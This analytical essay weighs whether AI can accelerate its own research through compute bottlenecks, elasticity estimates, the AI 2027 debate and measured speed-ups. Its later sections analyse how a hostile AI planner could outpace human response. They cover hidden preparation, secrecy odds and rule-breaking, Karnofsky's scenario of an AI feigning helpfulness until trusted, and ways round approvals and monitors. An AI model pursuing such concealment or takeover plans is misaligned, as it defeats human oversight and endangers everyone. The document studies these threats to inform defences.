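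The research group Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It took an elasticity of 0.7, which two economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit below 6. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson sets out this argument and responds to it. He says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and about 100.

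The limit also depends on the weight α, which Davidson sets at a half. If companies spend sensibly, α should match the share of research spending that goes on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the limit falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

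### How rigid methods can add up to a flexible one

Most estimates of ρ measure what happens over a short time when firms get more workers but no more machines. Over longer periods, economists find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, with ρ close to 0. Davidson takes an explanation from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones whose model came up earlier). At first, the extra workers have to share the existing equipment and methods. Later, people invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines.

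Suppose a laboratory has three ways to get a research result, and each needs thinking and compute in fixed proportions.

| Method | Thinking per result | Compute per result | Results a day from 1 unit of compute | Thinking needed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small runs, careful extrapolation | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Tiny runs, very heavy analysis | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

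A laboratory that can switch methods gets 10 results a day with 100 times the thinking and 100 results a day with 10,000 times, which are the speed-ups the formula gives at ρ = 0. A laboratory that used only full-size runs would gain nothing from the extra thinking. An economist who saw only the inputs and results would conclude that thinking replaces compute quite easily, even though no single method allows any replacement.

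Jones showed mathematically that this can happen in general. It requires a rich supply of methods whose quality follows a Pareto distribution. Each time the standard doubles, the chance that a new method meets it falls by the same proportion, so excellent methods are rare but keep turning up. The earlier search calculation used a bell curve, under which excellent plans become rare much faster, so searching through more plans soon stopped helping.

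The supply of methods could also run out. If every trustworthy method needed at least 0.05 units of compute per result, the laboratory could never get more than 20 results a day. This limit is another form of the minimum waiting time, and the argument about ρ is largely about whether methods like the one in the last row exist.

Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could make the long-run adjustment in "days or weeks" instead of years or decades. This is more plausible for AI research than for a factory, because a new research method is mostly software and needs no new production line. But someone still has to check that small training runs predict what happens in a large model, and training a large model can take months.

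Small training runs may understate the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for initial training by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and nearly 100, so a researcher who tested only small models would have missed most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that if improvements help only at large scale, better algorithms might achieve little until a company has more chips to run them on.

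### Davidson's other arguments

Davidson has several more reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. He calls this extrapolation "truly heroic". The size of the extrapolation is a good reason to distrust the sceptics' figures, but it doesn't support any other figure.

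The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times.

Davidson then argues that research needs experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those grow as the models grow. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, so progress should have slowed if they were essential. But over part of that period, the leading companies also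 doubled or tripled their staff each year. The extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments, in which case the shortage was already holding back progress.

Davidson gives most weight to the variety of routes to better AI. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the software around a model, or have models generate useful training data. He thinks only one of these has to work and expects companies to use whichever needs the least compute, much as a planner might avoid a slow step by choosing a different plan.

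From this he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks values in this range give similar results until thinking has increased about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the pace with 1,000 times the thinking is already three times as high at ρ = 0 as at −0.2.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in less than a year, with no new hardware. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, a common estimate, that would be ten and a half years of progress in one. A speed-up limit of 5.7 would rule this out, while a limit of 32 would allow it only with about 1,000 times as much thinking, or more if ideas get harder to find along the way. One recent estimate is that efficiency now grows tenfold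 a year, which would make the same increase equal to five years of progress.

### Opposite answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company should buy many more chips per researcher if it can easily substitute one for the other, but keep the ratio about the same if it needs them in fixed proportions.

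The first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so thinking could speed up research without limit. The second estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two estimates differ in their second input. The first uses compute, and the second uses experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need 100 times as many calculations, so an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Suppose the company also spends a larger share of its budget on compute. Measured in calculations, it has bought far more of something that became cheaper, which would suggest that compute can take over work from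 researchers. Measured in large experiments, it has spent more on something that became more expensive, which would suggest that the company can't do without those experiments.

The answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size. If a run a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number for how well people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. They show that this number doesn't affect the result as long as it stays constant. If AI systems became steadily better than people at extrapolating, the number would rise, and the second estimate would be too pessimistic.

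The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Both are co-authors of the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

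### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find evidence for both sides in the history of the American economy. In their model, a machine can take over any task from a person, but more output from one task can't make up for a shortage in another. If output were infinite at every task except one, total output would equal the output of that one task, which they call a weak link.

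Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated only the tasks they had already automated by 1950. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks. Ever faster machines doing a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little, much as faster thinking achieves little within a fixed plan. However, automating those additional tasks took more than 70 years, and the estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT.

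In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Jones and Tonetti point out that when firms can choose which tasks to automate, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals the elasticity between tasks. This supports Davidson's view that a short-run estimate is a poor guide to what happens once methods can change. But their model assumes that every task is essential, so new methods can only do tasks more cheaply and can't leave any out.

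Deciding what to work on may be one of the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### The argument over AI 2027

In 2025 a group of forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research speeds up. They estimated that people working without AI help or extra compute would need more than a century to reach superintelligence. They divided this time by the speed-up they expected at each stage: 5 once AI could do all the coding, 25 once it matched the best human researchers, then 250 and finally 2,000.

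Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that a speed-up of this size requires nearly every part of the work to get faster. AI research involves many tasks, such as collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. If AI didn't help with tasks that make up just 1% of the work, progress could speed up by at most 100 times.

The forecasters had anticipated a version of this. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI doesn't speed that up at all. By Amdahl's law, research could then go at most twice as fast. But if AI chose much better experiments, each one would teach researchers more, and overall progress could more than double. Newman accepted that this could happen to some extent, but thought research involved too many different activities for better choices of experiments to make up for all the bottlenecks.

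Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the stages. AI 2027 defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the whole job at least as well as the best people, including whichever part would otherwise hold it back. It also runs about 30 times faster, so even tasks it did no better than a person would take it a thirtieth of the time. Any limit would therefore have to come from compute, and a sceptic would have to show that researchers couldn't get around that limit.

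Greenblatt thought they largely could. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would then use compute 100 times (10 × 10) as well as that employee. This is a long extrapolation from a guess, and using the survey's figure of six instead of ten would give 36. If one experiment in 20 now teaches researchers something useful, perfect choices alone could multiply the useful results by at most 20. Further gains would have to come from smaller or more informative experiments.

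Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each stage, since the definitions rule it out. He added that such broad abilities might take longer to develop than he had assumed. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, because even a minor shortage of compute, data or human expertise would prevent a factor of 2,000. Greenblatt also thought the speed-ups in AI 2027 were too high, though he believed its estimates of how long people alone would take were somewhat too long.

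### A company with slow researchers

One of Newman's critics then imagined an AI company with as much compute as OpenAI, but only 300 staff. They are no better than the median American in their field, and they think and write code 100 times more slowly than real people. The critic argued that this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI. If slower and worse researchers could reduce progress so much, the critic reasoned, faster and better ones should be able to increase it by a lot.

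The formula shows why this doesn't follow. With equal weights and fixed compute, it gives these results for the change in thinking speed alone:

| ρ | Researchers 100 times slower: progress slows by | Researchers 100 times faster: progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 times | 2.0 times |
| −0.4 | 26 times | 3.9 times |
| −0.2 | 17 times | 6.0 times |
| 0 | 10 times | 10 times |

Under this formula, when thinking and computing power can't easily replace each other, losing most of the thinking cuts progress drastically, and adding more thinking soon stops helping. A large loss for the slow company therefore implies a small gain for the fast one. Someone who is sure that the slow company would make almost no progress should, under the same formula, expect a low limit on the fast company's gains.

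The thought experiment is more persuasive as an argument about methods. People at the slow company could do very little thinking per chip. They would probably try thousands of variations by brute force, and might see no way to do research with less compute. Real researchers, who think 100 times faster, know methods that would never have been worthwhile there. These researchers may be just as unable to imagine the methods that would suit a mind 100 times faster than theirs. Newman replied that his doubts came mostly from the parts of improving models other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

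### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Several organisations have tried to measure the effect on people who do technical work.

| Date | Who | Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Experienced programmers in a METR trial | Time taken on real tasks | 0.84 (they were slower) |
| 2025 | Anthropic's engineers and researchers | Their own estimate | 1.5 |
| Early 2026 | Technical workers in a METR survey | Their own estimate | 1.4 to 2 |
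| March 2026 | 130 of Anthropic's research staff | Their own estimate | About 4 |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic's engineers | Code added per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |

Measured speed-ups from AI are clearly trending upwards, but their sizes are hard to interpret. METR's first trial, which randomly assigned tasks, is the most rigorous measurement here but also the most out of date. METR (2026) tried to repeat it, but the result was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR's later survey (METR, 2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since people can use AI to do more things without doing the important ones any sooner.

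Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the last two figures in the table. It says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat high too. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the rise in code plausibly means researchers have become more than twice as productive.

These are increases in the amount of thinking, L, and the pace of progress would rise by less. If L has increased fourfold and compute is fixed, the formula with equal weights gives a pace of 1.6 times the original at ρ = −1, 1.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 2 at ρ = 0. These speed-ups are well below the fivefold one that AI 2027 forecasts from a superhuman coder, but at or above the top of its 1.05 to 1.6 range for the stage before. A fourfold increase also can't settle the argument about ρ, because the sceptics' and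 the optimists' values give almost the same pace until L has increased much further.

Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. The company describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. It has responded partly by changing the plan, so that an AI reviewer reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. Staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue, like the scientists with growing lists of untested hypotheses.

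The clearest evidence that thinking can save compute comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, which would let a laboratory run about 52 such experiments in the time one used to take. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and companies have already worked hard on the code they use for their largest models. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced the training time of the company's own language models by 1%.

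In another of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two people closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. However, their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, as a sceptic about small experiments would expect.

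METR's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR first applied this measure to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, the early results were unimpressive, though newer models may do better.

AI progress as a whole has sped up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of this in three of the four capability measures it examined. The cause seems to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

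### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra compute or staff. They measure AI capability with an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, and estimate that each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if productivity has since risen fourfold, that is only 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold rise.

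They stress that this is a rough calculation. The gain per point seems to be growing, so the feedback could become strong enough later. But it could weaken again if AI improves only some parts of the process, because the other parts would limit the overall speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone forces a company to spread the same chips over more tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough that each doubling of total research effort produces more than enough progress for the next doubling. This requires a measure of the return on each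 kind of improvement to exceed 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Both estimates exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate also relies on the strong assumption that whenever AI can handle tasks twice as long, it takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

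Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for experiments. Including experimental compute would tend to make an explosion less likely. The two uses also compete for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If a company with a fixed stock of chips moved half of its experimental chips to running AI researchers, it could do far more thinking, but the maximum pace its experiments allow would fall by half.

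To measure how well thinking replaces experiments, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. But with equal weights, twice the thinking would raise the pace by 33% at ρ = −1 and by 41% at ρ = 0, and few managers could reliably tell those apart. Ten times the thinking would raise it by 82% and 216%, respectively. A company could test the tenfold increase by giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips.

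## Plans made against people who can respond

People can decide to stop a planner, unlike chips and cell cultures, which can delay one. If an AI system worked towards something that people opposed, they could turn off its computers or refuse to fill its orders. Its plan would have to finish before they noticed it and acted, so its success would depend on how long the plan took compared with how quickly people reacted.

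### The exposed part of a plan

Let T be the plan's duration, D the time from its start until its opponents notice it, and R the time they then need to stop it. The plan succeeds if

T − D < R.

The left-hand side is the plan's *exposed time*. If nobody notices the plan before it finishes, it succeeds however quickly people could have responded. Here are two plans, with all figures in days:

| | Slow plan | Fast plan |
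|---|---|---|
| Duration (T) | 300 | 12 |
| Noticed after (D) | 295 | 0 |
| Exposed time (T − D) | 5 | 12 |
| Response time (R) | 8 | 8 |
| Result | Succeeds | Fails |

The slow plan takes 25 times as long as the fast one and still works, but people would have stopped it if they had noticed it four days earlier. The fast plan would have worked against opponents who needed two weeks to respond.

Engineers make a similar comparison for partly automated cars, which signal the driver to take over when they can't handle a situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, defines takeover time as the time from this signal to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the system disengages. The driver may still crash after that first input. R likewise has to include all the time until people have stopped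 the plan.

Thinking faster may do little to shorten the time during which people can see a plan and respond to it. The thinking happens inside a computer, where people may not notice it, while the visible steps are mostly physical and slow. Suppose a plan needs 100 days of hidden thinking at human speed, followed by six days of visible work. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the whole plan from 106 days to seven, but people still have six days to respond. A fast thinker gains more by finding a plan with a shorter visible part, even if that plan includes a lot of hidden waiting. It can also revise its plan while its opponents are still discussing the last version.

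People who notice a plan may still misunderstand it or be unable to stop it. German commanders knew about the Normandy landings within hours in June 1944, but Allied deception had convinced them that a bigger landing would follow near Calais, so they kept strong forces there for weeks. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project long before it produced a bomb, but the Soviet Union had no way to stop it.

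### What secrecy rules out

A hidden plan runs some risk of discovery every day. To succeed against an eight-day response, the slow plan has to go unnoticed for 292 days and the fast plan for four. If the daily chance of discovery is constant, their chances of success are:

| Daily chance of discovery | 300-day plan | 12-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 96% |
| 10% | Almost 0 | 66% |
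| 50% | Almost 0 | 6% |

Waiting makes a planner that has to hide more likely to be noticed, unless it looks completely innocent while it waits. A short plan can be ten times as likely as a long one to attract attention on any given day and still be less likely to attract it overall.

Secrecy also makes it harder to save time by doing many things at once. The chemist who covered every branch in one round needed 1,023 experiments instead of ten. If each experiment had a 0.1% chance of exposing the work, the chance of staying hidden would fall from 99% to 36%. The Manhattan Project kept its work from the public while employing more than 100,000 people, but it had the authority and money of a wartime government. A planner hiding from governments would have neither, and its large purchases might prompt questions.

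Failed attempts also do more harm to the plan when people can respond. If a plan has ten untried steps and each works 90% of the time, all ten work on the first attempt only 35% of the time. An ordinary planner can then fix what went wrong and try again, but a hidden one may have revealed itself. Designing for several possibilities can help. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of GPS satellites. Their builders programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the satellites would have worked either way. But the builders knew which theory was in question, and a planner can't prepare in this way for a problem it hasn't thought of.

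An AI system would also depend on the people it was working against, who make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its computers. Some power stations and solar panels could run for a while without staff, but nobody would be making spare parts. To stay in control for long, the AI would need either enough people to keep working for it or machines that could replace them. Building those machines would be a huge industrial project, even though fast minds can, as Bostrom points out, do much of their work digitally. But the AI might not have to build them itself if people were already building them for their own reasons.

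### What breaking the rules makes possible

An actor that ignores law and safety can use plans that a lawful planner can't. It can build without permits, take equipment instead of earning the money to buy it, and skip tests whose only purpose is to protect other people. For example, it wouldn't have waited about two months to check the Covid vaccines for side effects.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI will transform society quickly, partly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through that process. Their reasons for expecting slow economic change therefore don't show that attacks would be slow.

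Breaking a rule saves less time when following it would have produced useful information. A planner that skips a safety trial may not find out that its product doesn't work. Breaking rules may also attract attention sooner, since a victim of theft, for example, has a reason to investigate. But legal responses can be very slow. xAI had its Memphis chips running about a year before the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over the site's unpermitted turbines.

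Conflict can leave a planner with better or worse options, depending on what causes its longest waits. Ignoring the rules could save years if the main delay is getting permission, but if the main delay is building a factory, the planner still has to build it and now has to hide it too.

### Why some people expect an AI to find a way

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity, much as a strong chess program will beat an amateur even though nobody can predict its moves. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a possible route. According to an online review, the AI in the book's scenario secretly gathers resources and causes a slow worldwide disaster that only it can partly relieve. Hoping for relief, people give it more and more computing power, which it uses to build robots that replace human workers.

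This plan is slow and relies on people's cooperation for much of its length. It still works after people notice the disaster because they respond by giving the AI more power instead of shutting it down. The scenario is specific enough for a critic to ask whether people would do that, or how long it would take to build the robots.

Yudkowsky had earlier sketched a faster route, which he called a "lower-bound model" of what a powerful AI could do, meaning that a smarter planner should be able to do at least as well. *Contra EY*, a sceptical reply, observes that he gave no explicit timeline and showed little interest in exactly how the AI would win. If the sketch didn't work, some other route might still exist, but the sketch would no longer be evidence for one.

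Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. He assumes that training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

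These copies could do an enormous amount of thinking, but they would have to run on computers. Karnofsky accepts that if their hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down the sites housing most of their servers. He suggests that AI systems could avoid this by recruiting human allies, concealing what they were doing or waiting until they controlled enough property and equipment. He also writes more generally that they would probably "find some way" to become safe from shutdown. These are partial plans, and he doesn't estimate how long each would take or how visible it would be, so they don't show that the systems would be vulnerable for a short enough time.

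Karnofsky explains why a plan might be exposed only briefly. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions also have them, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, similarly describes a takeover as a period of covert preparation followed by an open period.

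In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggests an even more patient strategy. An AI could be as helpful and harmless as possible and wait. People would come to trust it, put it in charge of more and more, and keep making AI more capable on their own.

In this plan, people would carry out the slow steps themselves by building the data centres and handing over the decisions. There would be no hostile act for them to notice until the end. The plan is clearer than the general claim that an AI would find some way to succeed, because companies already want to take many of these steps. But waiting is risky for the AI, since its developer might replace it within months with a system that has different goals. Karnofsky also thinks AI systems at different companies could have trouble coordinating with one another.

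### Why others expect it to fail

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that thinking faster gives little advantage in most areas, because most work doesn't need fast reactions or long series of rapid calculations. Where work does need these, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

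Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to expand testing gradually to avoid endangering people. The self-driving example is good evidence about companies that have to drive safely. A reckless developer could have gathered data faster, though it would still have needed cars and roads, and its crashes would have drawn attention. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it doesn't show how quickly an armed conflict could unfold.

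Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with major decisions. A system that took every instruction too literally would fail these early tests, but one following Karnofsky's patient strategy would pass. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. If this works, people could discover a hostile plan before the system visibly acted on it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is less confident. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes both the speed limits and the idea that people could control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals.

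In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would have trouble finding human allies, which would rule out many plans. But some people might help without superhuman persuasion, because the AI paid them well or because they believed it would win and wanted to be on its side.

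The sceptical essay *Limits to Learning* argues that because nobody has ever taken over the world, an AI would have to learn how by "trying and conspicuously failing". A chess program can practise in private because people designed chess and a computer can simulate it perfectly, but no computer can do the same for the whole world. If the essay is right, every takeover plan includes a visible failure that warns people.

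To test whether this step is unavoidable, suppose the AI can't risk a single failure that people would recognise as hostile. It could still learn from records of other people's failures, and it could practise openly by doing ordinary work in business, logistics or security, where its mistakes would look ordinary. This wouldn't teach it everything it needed, so *Limits to Learning* has a good argument against a sudden takeover by an inexperienced AI. The argument is much weaker against an AI that has spent years running part of the economy. The essay treats this second case as the main danger, because people could come to depend so heavily on a group of AI systems that they could no longer turn them off.

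*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. He suggests that a supercomputer might relate to people as an elephant does to a mouse. The elephant's brain is far larger, but that doesn't let it control mice. This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers power from intelligence alone, but it doesn't identify a step that would stop the AI or show that any particular plan would fail.

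### How defenders can respond sooner

People can also choose their plans and use AI to carry them out. Suppose the eight-day response to the slow plan consists of three days to work out what is happening, three to agree on what to do and two to shut down the equipment. If AI made the first step 100 times faster, the response would still take 5.03 days, because Amdahl's law applies to defenders too and the other two steps would take as long as before. The slow plan's exposed time is five days, so it would succeed by less than an hour. If leaders had also agreed on a response in advance and needed only a day to confirm it, they could stop the plan in 3.03 days.

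But making people decide faster can be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times as fast, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to choose his response to an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

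Defenders can act quickly with less danger if the action is easy to reverse. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, even if nobody yet understands the cause. If the alarm was false, trading resumes after the pause. An automatic attack on a suspected enemy would be equally fast, but nobody could reverse it.

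Defenders may gain more from AI than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point to software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years it has worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a defensive tool. But finding a flaw is mostly thinking, while repairing it in thousands of hospitals and power stations takes organisations a long time, a delay that attackers can avoid. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and want governments to help them prepare.

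### Adding slow steps on purpose

Defenders can also make the other side's plan take longer. A time lock on a bank vault makes even a clever robber wait, unless there is another way in. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. That gives the exchange time to update its prices before very fast traders can take advantage of old ones. Nobody can trade on IEX without the delay, but a trader can usually buy the same shares on another exchange.

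The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. A four-day hold during the last five days of the slow plan would raise its exposed time to nine days, and people would stop it. The same hold on day 100 would only lengthen the hidden part. At a daily discovery risk of 0.1%, that would raise the chance of discovery by less than half a percentage point, unless somebody used the four days to investigate.

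A planner can also apply for permission early and do other work while it waits. A 30-day waiting period adds no time to a plan with 60 days of other work to do in the meantime. To prevent this, the people who set the rule could start the 30 days only once the planner has said exactly what it intends to do, and restart them if it changes anything.

AI developers could delay updates to give safety testing time to catch up. Systems may change faster than people can assess the changes and respond, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls control lag. If a company updates an AI system every month and a proper assessment takes three months, the company will always be using a version nobody has fully assessed. It could hold back each update until the assessment was finished, but a competitor that didn't wait would have a newer system.

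Requiring human approval is another kind of deliberate delay, and it works badly for a system that acts very often. If an AI takes 10,000 actions a day, one person working eight hours has less than three seconds to check each. Spending a minute on each would take 21 people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if every action needed approval, either the reviewer would approve actions without really checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe one. If only ten actions a day needed approval, one person could spend 48 minutes on each, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

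A company could have another AI do the checking, as Anthropic does with its code. This removes most of the delay, but the check then depends on the second AI being reliable and not sharing the first one's hostile aims.

Whether a planner can bypass a required approval depends on what the approval controls. If a machine won't start until someone in the room turns a key, the planner can't start it by purely digital means. It could still persuade or deceive the person with the key into turning it, or it might be able to use a different machine.

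Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar objection to restricting access to powerful AI models. They call this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and estimate that it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by at most a few months. They would use that time to strengthen defences at many later steps, such as screening orders for dangerous materials. An attacker who obtained a powerful model would still have to get past those defences.

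Adding defences to one route does nothing about the others, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about blocking a single path to disaster. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past any given barrier, independently of the others. If there is only one route, with three barriers in a row, the attacker has a 12.5% chance of success. If there are three routes with one barrier each, the chance that at least one is open is 87.5%. Defenders with a well-guarded route may therefore gain more from looking for an unguarded one than from adding another barrier to the first.
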